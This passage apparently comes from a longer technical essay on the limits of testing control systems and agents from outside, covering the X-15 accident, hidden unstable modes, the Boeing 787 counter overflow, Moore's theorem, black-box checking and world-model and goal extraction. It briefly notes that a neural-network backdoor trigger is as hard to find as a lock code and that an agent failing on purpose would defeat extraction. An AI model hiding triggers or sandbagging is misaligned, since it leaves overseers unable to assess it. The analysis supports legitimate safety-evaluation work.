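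When the command is larger, the actuator falls behind. It is still moving up after the command has turned down, and it reverses only when the two meet. For amplitudes above about 12 degrees, its motion becomes a triangular wave with a peak of πR/(2ω), which is 10 degrees here. The wave lags behind the command by

φ = arccos[πR/(2ωA)].

The phase lag grows with the amplitude of the command. It is 34 degrees at an amplitude of 12 degrees, 48 degrees at 15, and 60 degrees, or about a quarter of a second, at 20.

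Describing-function analysis extends the theory of linear loops by replacing the actuator, at each amplitude, with the gain and phase shift that it applies to a sine wave of that size. The calculation ignores the higher frequencies in the triangular wave, on the assumption that the rest of the loop filters them out. For a fully saturated actuator, the gain is 4R/(πωA) and the lag is φ. The loop then has a different L for each amplitude, and an oscillation can sustain itself at any amplitude for which L passes through −1.

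A loop with excellent margins can fail in this way. Consider

L = 2(s+1)/s²,

which describes a plant that accumulates the controller's actions and a controller that responds to the error and to its running total. For small motions, the phase margin is about 65 degrees, and the loop is stable at any positive gain. The loop does not amplify disturbances at any frequency.

At 1.27 radians per second, this L has a magnitude of 2 and a lag of 128 degrees. Suppose the command calls for about two and a half times the speed that the actuator can reach. The saturated actuator then halves the gain and adds 52 degrees of lag, which brings the magnitude to 1 and the total lag to 180 degrees, the critical point. Oscillations smaller than this die away, and larger ones grow. The loop would be stable at any gain without the added lag, so the lag causes the instability. Solving the equations exactly gives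 an oscillation at 1.28 radians per second, so the approximation is very good in this case. Klyde's thesis on oscillations that involve the pilot uses a variant of this method to predict limit cycles, with the X-15 as the case study.

### Two explanations of the loss

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated heading drifted to about 15 degrees and stayed near there for a while, as in the accident. The aircraft then left its planned path near the top of the climb and began to spin, and the adaptive gain system went into a limit cycle. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. Dydek and colleagues concluded that the failure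 had changed the aircraft more than the MH-96's adjustable gains could accommodate. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) is a longer version of the paper.

NASA reopened the case to determine what had gone wrong in the aircraft's systems, and published its review as *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014). *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) drew on reconstructed flight data and a simulation of the adaptive controller. In 2017, Orr and Dennehy traced the final oscillation to a latent error in the filters that protected the structure from resonance, and concluded that adaptation had not been a causal factor. The filter design had ignored how the actuators behave when they reach their rate limit. The filters' lag was acceptable as long as the actuators kept up, but an actuator at its rate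 limit added its own lag.

Dydek and colleagues write that no recorded flight data from the crash were available and rely on an account reconstructed from radio transcripts. But Thompson and Welsh had published traces of the altitude, attitude, servo position and pitch gain decades earlier. Those traces fit poorly with a crippled right tail surface. In the simulation, the damaged surface can move only 6 degrees either way, a range of 12 degrees, but on the real aircraft both surfaces swung symmetrically through 20 degrees. The electrical noise had also stopped 44 seconds before the oscillation began.

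The most important difference between the actuator models is the rate limit. Dydek and colleagues give their tail actuators a natural frequency of 90 cycles per second and a limit of 30 degrees in either direction, but mention no rate limit. Such an actuator would complete most of a 20-degree movement in about 0.004 seconds, while the real one needed 0.77 seconds. A model without a rate limit cannot produce the sawtooth motion in the flight record, so the limit cycle in their model must have a different cause. The evidence on the final oscillation favours Orr and Dennehy.

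Whether it clears the adaptive feature is less certain. Thompson and Welsh say that feature "cannot be absolved", because it was supposed to work despite such practical limits, and the gain was at its maximum when it should have been falling. Orr's co-authors in 2014 list the design of the adaptive gain control among the contributing factors. They also judge that disengaging the MH-96 when Adams changed sticks would probably have prevented the oscillation, which implicates the controller but not necessarily its adaptation. The two views are partly about different questions. A fixed gain at the same high level could have produced the same oscillation, so in that sense adaptation was not needed. But the gain was so high at that moment because of how the MH-96 set it.

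Both groups had an interest in the answer. Dydek and colleagues were proposing a newer adaptive controller to replace designs like the MH-96. Orr and VanZwieten's *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles* presents a modern version of a classical adaptive method. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive controller for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15.

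### What tests and inspection could have found

No test with small signals could have revealed this fault. At the frequency of the final oscillation, an actuator limited to 26 degrees per second responds to any command below 6.4 degrees just as an unlimited one would, so measuring the margins for longer or more precisely would not help. The MH-96's continuous self-test had the same weakness, and large signals could also stop it from working.

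Larger signals had already exposed part of the problem on the ground simulator and on the two flights with a brief loss of roll control. Exposing all of it would have required a test that combined large movements, maximum gain and dense air. Creating that combination in flight could have destroyed the aircraft, but a ground rig with real actuators could reproduce it safely. *Ground and flight test methods for determining limit cycle and structural resonance* describes ground tests that NASA used to predict limit cycles, and compares the predictions with flight data from the X-15 and three other aircraft.

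Adaptation also limits how long any measurement stays valid. If engineers measure a gain margin of 6 dB and the controller then doubles its gain, no margin remains. On Adams's flight, the gain was repeatedly below its critical value during the electrical noise and at its maximum in the spin soon afterwards. The change depended on the noise, his commands and the aircraft's motion, so a margin measured during the climb would have been little use for predicting stability in the dive. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, points out that the usual gain and phase margins apply only once an adaptive controller's parameters have settled. While they are still changing, often during demanding manoeuvres, engineers need other measures. Orr and VanZwieten add that many adaptive designs are impractical for high-risk aerospace systems because their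 stability analysis is intractable or does not fit the classical certification requirements.

Inspection did not prevent the accident either, although the engineers had designed the system and could examine every circuit. Thompson and Welsh say that the system functioned as designed. The fault lay in the combination of the filters and the saturated actuators, so an analyst could find it on paper only by including the rate limit in the calculation. A mathematical proof of stability also depends on which limits it includes. Dydek and colleagues state that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with their replacement controller, which has such a proof. The proof accounts for a limit on how far an actuator can move but not on how fast.

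## Hidden internal state: a cancelled mode, the Boeing 787 counter and Moore's theorem

Larger test signals could have exposed the X-15-3's fault on the ground. Other faults stay hidden however large the signal is, because they lie in a part of the system's internal state that the signal does not affect or the measurement does not show. A system's state is the set of internal values that, together with future inputs, determines what the system will do. An aircraft's state includes its speed and attitude, and a computer program's state includes the contents of its memory.

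### A loop with perfect margins that diverges

Suppose the plant is P = 1/(s−1) and the controller is K = (s−1)/(s+1). Left alone, the plant diverges, because its pole at +1 makes any disturbance grow by a factor of about 2.7 every second. The controller's numerator cancels the plant's denominator, which leaves the loop transfer function

L = PK = 1/(s+1)

and a response to commands of L/(1+L) = 1/(s+2).

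Both look excellent. If the plant responds g times as strongly as expected, the closed-loop pole moves to −(1+g), which is stable for every positive g, so the gain margin is unlimited. The sensitivity, (s+1)/(s+2), does not exceed 1 in magnitude at any frequency, so L stays at least 1 away from the critical point −1. In the model of the X-29A at Mach 0.90, L came within 0.37 of that point. An assessor who swept the command and computed L from the responses, as the X-29A team did, would judge this loop safe.

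Now let a disturbance d push on the plant by adding to the controller's action. The response of the output y to d is

P/(1+L) = (s+1)/((s−1)(s+2)),

and the unstable pole is back. A constant push of 0.01 moves the output past 1 after five seconds and to about 147 after ten.

The internal equations show why the commands missed this. Write x for the plant's state, which is also the output y, r for the command and e = r − x for the error. The controller needs one internal variable, z, and the loop obeys

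dx/dt = x + u + d,
dz/dt = −z + e,
u = e − 2z.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives, for the difference h = x − z,

dh/dt = h + d.

The equation for h no longer contains the command r, so if h starts at exactly zero, no command can move it, however large or fast. Any push on the plant does move h, which then doubles every 0.69 seconds.

Engineers call a pattern such as h, which grows or decays at its own rate, a mode. Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, define a system as controllable if its inputs can bring it from any state to any other in any given time, and as observable if its initial state can be worked out from a record of its inputs and outputs. In the example, h is uncontrollable from the command but observable in the output, which diverges as soon as h does. In the X-29A section, adding a test signal was enough to distinguish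 two plants that looked the same in passive recordings. Here the signal also has to enter where it can affect h.

In an example from Skogestad and Postlethwaite, the controller instead contains the unstable pole and the plant cancels it. The plant is (s−1)/(s+1) and the controller is k(s+1)/(s(s−1)). With k = 1, the effect of a constant disturbance of size 1 at the plant's output fades to less than 0.0001 within ten seconds, but the controller's action grows to about −22,000 in that time. Someone who watched only the output would see a well-behaved loop until the actuator reached its limit.

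Both examples need an exact cancellation, which Skogestad and Postlethwaite point out is impossible in practice because of modelling errors. If the pole of the first plant is at 1.01 instead of 1, a constant command weakly excites the unstable mode. The growing part of the response starts at about 0.2 per cent of the command and takes more than five seconds to become as large as the intended response. A test of one or two seconds could easily miss it in the noise, but a ten-second test would reveal it.

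A state can also be controllable and observable in theory but not in practice. Skogestad and Postlethwaite consider four water tanks in a row, each flowing into the next. An operator who varies only the temperature of the water entering the first tank can in theory bring all four to any set of temperatures at a chosen moment. But for the tanks to be alternately one degree above and one degree below their starting temperature, from one tank to the next, after 400 seconds, the inflow temperature has to swing by more than 100 degrees. The first tank's initial temperature can also be calculated in theory from measurements of the last tank, but the result is very sensitive to noise.

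### Internal stability

These cases motivate a stricter definition of stability. A system is internally stable if a bounded signal injected anywhere produces only bounded signals everywhere, and no component contains a hidden unstable mode. For a loop of one plant and one controller, the assessor can inject a signal at the plant's input or its output and measure the controller's action and the plant's output each time, which gives four responses. Skogestad and Postlethwaite prove that the loop is internally stable exactly when all four are stable. Both examples above fail this test.

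The proof assumes that neither the plant nor the controller has an unstable mode hidden within it. The four measurements cannot test that assumption. If a programmer added a variable to the controller that doubled every second and that no other line of code read, none of the four responses would change, whatever the test signal. The lecture slide *Pole-Zero Cancellations and Stability* makes the general point that, after a cancellation, transfer functions cannot show whether the hidden dynamics are stable. The slide therefore defines internal stability by the eigenvalues of the matrix in the system's internal equations, which must all have negative real parts. These eigenvalues, which are +1 and −2 in the first example, can only be calculated from the equations.

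A variable that keeps growing can cause problems even if nothing reads it. Skogestad and Postlethwaite treat unobservable states as outside the system and of no direct interest, except for unstable ones, because these eventually grow too large for the computer. In the usual 64-bit format for decimal numbers, a variable that starts at 1 and doubles every second exceeds the largest storable value after about 17 minutes, and what happens then depends on the software.

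### The Boeing 787's power counter

Every Boeing 787 had a much slower variable of this kind in 2015. Each of the aircraft's generator control units (GCUs), which manage the generators that supply its alternating current, contained a software counter that increased for as long as the unit had power. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned in an airworthiness directive (Federal Register, 2015) that the counter would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and put its unit into a failsafe mode.

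An aircraft has four main GCUs, one for each engine-mounted generator. If the crew had switched them all on at the same time, all four would enter failsafe mode together, and the aircraft would lose all AC power, whatever the phase of flight. The FAA judged that this could lead to a loss of control. It issued the rule without waiting for public comment and required operators to switch off the electrical power at least once every 120 days. The procedure took about an hour, and the rule applied to 28 aircraft registered in the United States.

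The number 248 suggests what kind of counter it was. A signed 32-bit integer can hold values up to 2³¹ − 1. If it goes up by one every hundredth of a second, it overflows after

2³¹ / 100 = 21,474,836 seconds,

or 248.6 days. The FAA published neither the size of the counter nor its rate, so this is an inference. An unsigned 32-bit counter with 200 ticks a second would overflow at exactly the same moment, and the failure time alone cannot distinguish the two.

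Ordinary flying gave no warning because nothing visible depended on the counter until it overflowed. A unit on day 247 supplied power just as it had on day 1. Operators could not gain evidence by adding up experience across the fleet either. If 28 aircraft each run for 120 days between power-offs, they accumulate more than nine years of service, but no counter gets even halfway to its limit. Estimating a failure rate from those nine years would mean treating each day as independent and equally likely to bring a failure, when in fact the failure could not happen before the 249th day of continuous power and was certain on that day.

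Redundancy did not help either. The four GCUs ran identical software and had started at the same time, so their failures were not independent. If they had been independent, with each GCU having a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight, all four would have failed together on one flight in a trillion.

Someone reading the code could have calculated when the failure would occur by finding the counter and dividing its maximum value by its rate. They would then have had to follow the code that used the counter to learn what an overflow did. The developers had access to the code, but the fault still reached aircraft in service. Access was not enough unless someone also checked how long the counter could run before it overflowed.

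Boeing discovered the fault in laboratory testing. The FAA gave no details of the test, so it is unclear how much the testers knew about the software. They could have left a unit running for eight months without knowing that it contained a counter. Testers who knew about the counter could instead have set it close to its limit and waited a few minutes. The case therefore does not show that tests from outside would have found the fault in a reasonable time.

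Switching off the power restarted the count, which kept the aircraft safe but left the fault in place. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then gave operators 12 months to install new software in all six of each aircraft's GCUs, after which the repeated power-offs could end.

### Moore's theorem

A faulty GCU and a sound one would have given the same results in any test shorter than 248 days. The mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that no finite test can rule out this kind of hidden difference. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) credits his paper with starting the study of how to test machines without seeing inside them.

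Moore considered machines with a finite number of states. Each input makes such a machine produce an output and either change state or stay in the same one. In a turnstile, for example, a coin produces no visible response but changes the state from locked to unlocked, so a push on the bar then has a different result. The tester chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but not the state.

The theorem is that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have given the same results, although some further experiment would distinguish the two. If the longest run in the experiment had N inputs, we can build a second machine that copies the first but also counts its inputs and behaves differently from input N + 1 onwards. The two machines give the same results throughout the experiment, but a run one input longer would distinguish them. Choosing each input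 based on earlier outputs does not help, because those outputs are identical for both machines.

The theorem does not imply that the second machine is likely. A tester can reasonably ignore that possibility for most turnstiles, because few engineers would build one that jams after its millionth coin. That judgement rests on knowledge of how people build turnstiles, not on the test. Engineers sometimes build such a machine by accident, as they did with the 787.

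### A lock with a billion codes

A dangerous state can be hard to find even when it is only a few steps away. Moore also described machines that work like combination locks. One example is a lock with a ten-digit keypad and a secret nine-digit code. Each correct digit moves the lock one state along a chain, and a wrong digit sends it back to the start. The lock needs only ten states, and anyone who knows the code can reach the last one with nine key presses, but there are a billion possible codes.

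Peled and colleagues use such locks to prove a lower limit on how long a test must be. Suppose a tester wants to be sure that a machine with at most n states and p possible input digits never reaches a state in which it stops responding. Suppose also that the machine is harmless and accepts every digit. If the tester declares it safe after fewer than p^(n−1) digits, at least one sequence of n − 1 digits has never occurred in the test. A lock with that sequence as its code would have given the same responses, so the test has not shown that the machine is safe. With ten states and ten digits, the test needs at least a billion key presses, which would take almost 32 years at one per second.

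Guessing the code correctly greatly reduces the number of inputs needed to confirm the fault, to on the order of n + p. The tester needs a few inputs to enter the code and one for each digit to check that the machine has stopped responding, which is about 20 key presses for the ten-state lock. An assessor who can read the transition table can find the code by reading nine of its entries and then demonstrate the fault from outside. A backdoor in a neural network poses a similar problem for a tester, except that the weights do not list the trigger in a table.

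### What a bound on the number of states buys

Moore's theorem fails if the tester knows in advance that the machine has at most n states, because the counting machine in the proof needs extra states to keep its count. *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* credits E. Mark Gold with showing in 1972 that a tester can identify a machine completely in finite time if the tester knows the number of states and can reset the machine to its initial state.

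The reason is that two machines with limited memory cannot differ only on very long tests. Suppose each machine has n states, and all 2n states are grouped so that no test of a given length can distinguish states in the same group. If making the tests one input longer splits no group, no longer test will split one either. Each added input must therefore create at least one new group until the splitting stops. There can be at most 2n groups, so it stops by length 2n − 1. If the two machines behave differently at all, some test of that length or shorter shows it. A tester could therefore try every sequence of up to 2n − 1 inputs, resetting the machine before each one. For ten states and ten possible input digits, that means about 10¹⁹ sequences.

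Conformance testing does better by starting from a specification, a model of how the machine should behave. M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently developed the best-known procedure, the W-method. The tester brings the machine to each specified state by a known route, applies every input sequence up to a limited length, and then applies a set of short sequences whose outputs distinguish the specified states. The middle sequences are meant to reach states that the specification does not contain. If the machine may have up to e extra states, these sequences must be up to e + 1 inputs long. *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning* (2024) proves that a machine with at most e extra states is equivalent to the specification if it passes all the tests.

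*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the number of tests as proportional to S²·I^(e+1), where S is the number of states in the specification and I the number of inputs. For a specification with ten states and ten inputs, and ignoring the constant factor, the formula gives the following:

| Extra states allowed | Number of tests | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
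|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 3 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 6 | 1 billion | 12 days |
| 9 | 1 trillion | 32 years |

The safety claim therefore depends on e, which the tests cannot determine. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, see no sensible way to limit the number of states of a black box to a small value, since each additional yes-or-no variable in the software can double it. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) likewise calls the limit hard to estimate in practice. Some limit always exists, because a computer's memory is finite, but one kilobyte of memory can be in about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states. A useful limit has to come from somebody who knows the design, and in that sense even a black-box test depends on knowledge of what is inside.

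Vaandrager and Melse replace the limit on the number of states with a limit on how deeply they are hidden. They assume that a tester can reach every state of the real machine by following one of a set of known scenarios and then applying at most k further inputs. The number of extra states this allows grows exponentially with k. They prove that several existing methods, including the W-method, find every fault under this assumption, while three other well-known methods sometimes miss one. The assumption suits faults that appear soon after a known scenario. It would not have covered the 787, whose faulty state was about two billion ticks from the start if the counter was the kind the arithmetic suggests.

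### Learning the machine from outside

A tester who has no specification can try to learn a model of the machine. In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that does this with two kinds of query. An output query is a sequence of inputs, which the tester answers by running the machine and recording its response. The answer to an equivalence query either confirms that the current model is correct or gives an input sequence on which the model and the machine differ. Each such counterexample reveals at least one new state, so L* needs at most n − 1 of them to learn a machine with n states. The number of queries grows only polynomially with n and with the length of the counterexamples.

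This is consistent with the billion key presses because L* leaves the search for the code to whoever answers its equivalence queries. For the nine-digit lock, L* soon proposes a one-state model that accepts every digit, and the answer to the query must then supply the code. A black box cannot answer such a query, so testers substitute conformance tests, which again depend on the assumption about the number of states.

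Black-box checking combines learning with a search for specific faults. The learner proposes a model of the machine, and a program called a model checker searches the model for a sequence that breaks a stated safety rule. If the checker finds one, the tester runs it on the real machine. The machine either breaks the rule too, which proves the fault, or responds differently, which the learner uses to correct the model. If the checker finds nothing, conformance tests look for differences between the model and the machine. Peled and colleagues proposed the method for buyers who must accept a system without seeing its design. They note that it also works without a known limit on the machine's number of states, but the guarantee then depends on how much time the tester spends.

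The method is good at finding faults. In *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested it on 77 models of real network protocols and embedded controllers. Where the full model could be learned, checking every intermediate model found violations with 3.4 per cent of the queries that checking only the final model needed. On a difficult set of industrial benchmarks from 2019, the method found 94 per cent of the violations even though it could not learn the full models. Pellen and colleagues also describe an earlier study of three servers for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, in which learned models showed that each server violated at least one functional requirement.

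These results are weaker evidence about faults that nobody has found, because the experiments simulated each system from a model learned earlier. Any state too deep for that earlier learning to reach would also be missing from the benchmark. Pellen and colleagues call a limit on the number of states a strong and typically unrealistic assumption, and they say the method's main goal is to find bugs quickly rather than to establish that a model is correct.

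Peled and colleagues also assume that the tester knows all the inputs, that the machine always responds in the same way from the same state, and that a reset returns it to its initial state. OpenAI's Codex, the programming agent in the first section, fits these assumptions poorly. The same prompt can produce different replies, and a new conversation does not undo changes the agent has made to files. Even in a simpler machine, resets can hide a fault. If a laboratory restarted a GCU before each short test, the counter would return to zero every time and would never reach day 248, however many tests the laboratory ran.

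## Inferring a controller's model and goal from its behaviour

The algorithms that learn a model of a machine from its behaviour do not use information about how well the machine performs. An assessor who knows that a controller succeeds at a task can sometimes deduce more, because some tasks require particular mechanisms inside the controller.

### Perfect correction needs an integrator

Suppose a constant disturbance d acts on the plant P = 1/(s+1). The output y obeys dy/dt = −y + u + d, where u is the controller's action. Without control, y settles at d. A proportional controller with a gain of 9 applies u = −9y, so y settles where −10y + d = 0, at a tenth of the disturbance. With a gain of 99, y settles at a hundredth of the disturbance. No finite gain brings y to zero, because this controller acts only when y is not zero.

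An integral controller keeps a running total, z, of the output y and applies the control input u = −z. Since dz/dt = y, the loop can settle only where y is zero. At that point z equals the disturbance d, so the control input cancels the disturbance exactly. This still holds if the plant responds twice as strongly as expected.

The deduction also works in reverse. If a linear controller K sees only y, the error that remains is

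P(0)·d / (1 + P(0)K(0)),

where P(0) and K(0) are the responses to constant signals. Unless the plant ignores constant signals altogether, this is zero only if K(0) is infinite, which means that K contains an integrator. An assessor who pushes steadily on the loop and sees the error vanish has detected part of the controller's memory without opening it.

The theorem must require the correction to survive changes in the plant, because a controller that measured d directly could subtract it without an integrator. If that controller's actuator were 10 per cent weaker than assumed, though, 10 per cent of the disturbance would remain. Francis and Wonham proved the general result for linear systems in 1976, and engineers call it the internal model principle. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* summarises it as requiring a system that adapts to a class of signals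 to contain a subsystem that can generate them. For a sine-wave disturbance, that subsystem is an oscillator at the same frequency. *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems* (2017) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for linear loops with several inputs and outputs. Hepburn and Wonham's later derivation needs further assumptions, one of which *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) finds hard to motivate.

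An assessor who knows that the controller contains an integrator knows to test it with a large disturbance. Suppose the actuator cannot push harder than 1, and a disturbance of 2 lasts for a minute. The output stays near 1, and z climbs to about 60. When the disturbance ends, the controller keeps pushing at full strength for about another minute, now in the wrong direction, until z has fallen back. Engineers call this windup, and small disturbances do not cause it.

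### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby made a much broader claim in the title of a 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their theorem, the state of the system and the regulator's action together determine an outcome, and a good regulator makes that outcome as predictable as possible. The simplest regulators that achieve this always choose the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby call this mapping from states to actions a model.

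A heater that switches to low in cool weather and high in cold weather mirrors the weather in this sense. But a regulator that keeps the level in a tank constant by leaving both valves shut is also perfect, and its "model" assigns the same action to every state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* and conclude that the theorem shows only that the regulator's policy, the rule by which it chooses its next action, is deterministic.

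The theorem does not cover every good regulator. If two heater settings work equally well in mild weather, a regulator that tosses a coin between them performs perfectly, but its action no longer depends on the weather alone. Conant and Ashby exclude such regulators as unnecessarily complex. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves a version that applies to every good regulator, but in that version the model can be trivial and is a description that an observer may choose to adopt. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) considers the original theorem's premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings. An assessor can therefore infer very little about a controller's internals from good regulation alone. The internal model principle allows stronger conclusions because it requires zero error on a whole range of plants.

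### Extracting a model of the plant from an agent

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result for agents that can pursue many different goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent observes the full state and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

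The assessor extracts the model by offering the controller choices. Suppose a robot's grip on a part succeeds with probability 0.7, which the assessor does not know. The robot can meet its goal in two ways: press a left button and then succeed at most k times in 100 attempts, or press a right button and then succeed more than k times. It cannot influence the result of an attempt, so its best choice is the button for the more likely outcome. A perfect agent presses right for every k up to 69 and left from 70 onwards, so the assessor estimates the probability as 70/100. The assessor only needs to see which button the robot presses, so the robot never has to make the 100 attempts.

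If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

Each of the 100 attempts involves two sub-goals, making the attempt and getting the result, and the button press adds one, so the depth is 201. For a perfect agent, the limit is 0.046, which is the standard deviation of the success rate over 100 attempts. For an agent with a failure rate of one half, it is 0.065. An agent that can handle goals this long must therefore have learned a good deal about its environment, even if it is fairly unreliable.

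The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001, the limit for the perfect agent is about 0.003, three times P, so the agent may never have learned that the event can happen. Safety assessors often care most about these events.

The result requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve in the next step while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that the policies of agents that are optimal for a single reward contain only part of the information about the environment.

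Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on different amounts of random experience, ten times for each setting. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. Good average performance was therefore enough for the extraction to work in this small environment, but the theorem does not guarantee the same result elsewhere.

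*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. For random agents, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything about the grip, so a failure rate of one half doesn't show that an agent has a world model. Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must master, though that number still grows exponentially with depth.

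A more serious objection is that no real agent is competent everywhere. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect deterministic agent whose action depends only on the current state and the goal will fail more often than that on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. At a depth of 100 and a low failure rate, their error bound is 0.67 per cent, compared with 5.31 per cent from the earlier theorem. In a 625-state maze, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly optimal routes, but often got stuck in loops on its way to the pen and paper.

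The certification compares the agent's choices with the true transition probability, so the assessor must already know that probability from a simulator, recorded data or system identification. Lu and colleagues also show why the policy alone is not enough. For a set of goals at which an agent performs badly, they can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy would count as competent. This weakens a proposal by Richens and colleagues to extract models from agents that understand an environment better than their supervisors do. Nobody has the true probabilities for such an environment, so nobody can check which parts of the extracted model to trust.

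Extraction can also understate what an agent knows. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent with a good model but poor planning may fail the test, while a method that reads its activations might still find the model. Extraction would also understate the knowledge of an agent that failed on purpose. Even a successful extraction shows only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

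### Disturbing a quantity to see whether the controller defends it

All these methods assume that the assessor knows the agent's goal. To find a controller's goal, an assessor can use the test for the controlled variable, which William Powers developed for psychology. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes the test. The assessor guesses which quantity the system controls, then applies a disturbance that would change that quantity if nothing opposed it. The guess is wrong if the quantity changes as predicted, and probably right if the system's actions cancel most of the change.

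Researchers tested the guess that beavers build dams to stop the sound of running water by playing the sound through a loudspeaker, and the beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker. In a computer demonstration, a person uses one slider to steady either the position, the shape or the tilt of a ball while the computer disturbs all three. The computer almost always identifies the one that the person chose. The slider's movements correlate best with the two that the person isn't controlling, so looking only for correlations with the action would give the wrong answer.

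The test can also measure how strongly the controller resists disturbances to the quantity. In the loop with a proportional gain of 9, a constant push that would have moved the output by 1 moves it by 0.1. This fraction is the sensitivity to a constant push, 1/(1 + L), so L is 9 for such a push. The controller's action is much less informative, just as the X-29A's motion barely showed a change in loop gain. The action is −0.9 with a gain of 9 and −0.99 with a gain of 99. Powers and colleagues call this the behavioural illusion, because the response appears to reflect the controller's properties but mostly reflects those of its environment.

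A positive result may still identify the wrong quantity. Cruise control resists hills and headwinds, which suggests that it controls the car's speed. But if it calculates speed from the rotation of the wheels, fitting smaller tyres makes the car go slower without the controller correcting it. The assessor has to find a disturbance like this one, which changes the car's speed relative to the wheels' rotation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a more drastic case, in which a thermostat's output is connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature falls, the thermostat increases the cooling, and the room gets colder still. A thermostat keeps the temperature steady only as long as its surroundings respond to its output in the usual way.

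### Which controllers are optimal for some goal?

Engineers often design a controller by writing down a cost and calculating the control law that minimises it. In 1964, Rudolf Kalman asked the reverse question: given a control law, is there a cost for which it is optimal? He considered linear plants with a single input and a quadratic cost, which adds up the squares of the errors and of the control effort over time. The answer is that a stable law is optimal for some such cost exactly when

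|1 + L| ≥ 1

at every frequency. The controller must have access to the plant's full state, and L is the loop transfer function measured at the plant's input.

For the plant 1/(s+1) with a proportional gain of k, the matching cost function is the integral of (k² + 2k)y² + u². A gain of 9 is therefore optimal for someone who weights squared error 99 times as heavily as squared effort. A gain of −0.5 also leaves the loop stable, but it pushes the output further in the direction of the error. The formula would give y² a weight of −0.75, which would reward errors, and the control law fails Kalman's condition.

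The condition keeps L at a distance of at least 1 from the critical point −1, which guarantees that the loop stays stable at any higher gain, at any gain down to half the design value, and with a phase error of up to 60 degrees. The first section's example, 25/(s³+10s²+10s+10), is stable but amplifies disturbances by up to 2.5 times, so no quadratic cost of this kind makes it optimal. The loop 2(s+1)/s² does meet the condition, and it minimises the integral of 4w² + u², where w is the running total of the error. Although this goal is sensible, the loop is not safe, because a rate-limited actuator can drive it into oscillation and the calculation left out the actuator's limit.

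The inferred cost also depends on the plant. If the plant were 1/(s−1), the same gain of 9 would imply a weight of 63 instead of 99. An assessor who is wrong about the plant will therefore infer the wrong goal. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) finds that for random processes over a limited time, the cost is not unique in general even when the assessor knows the plant.

### Many goals, one policy

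Inverse reinforcement learning applies Kalman's question to agents that make a sequence of choices and receive a numerical reward for each. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identify the main difficulty, which is that many different rewards can make the same policy optimal, and a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal. They suggest choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones, but this is a rule of thumb, and the behaviour does not support that reward over the others that make the policy optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that the ambiguity can remain even with unlimited data.

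Observing an optimal agent in many different environments can remove much of this ambiguity. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a worse ambiguity, which arises when the agent may not be optimal. The observer then has to infer both a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. Any reward is compatible with any policy if any planner is allowed.

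Consider a controller that protects a computer network. When an alarm goes off, it can disconnect the affected machine or leave it connected, and it always disconnects. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives three explanations:

| Reward for disconnecting | Reward for leaving connected | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Disconnect |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Disconnect |
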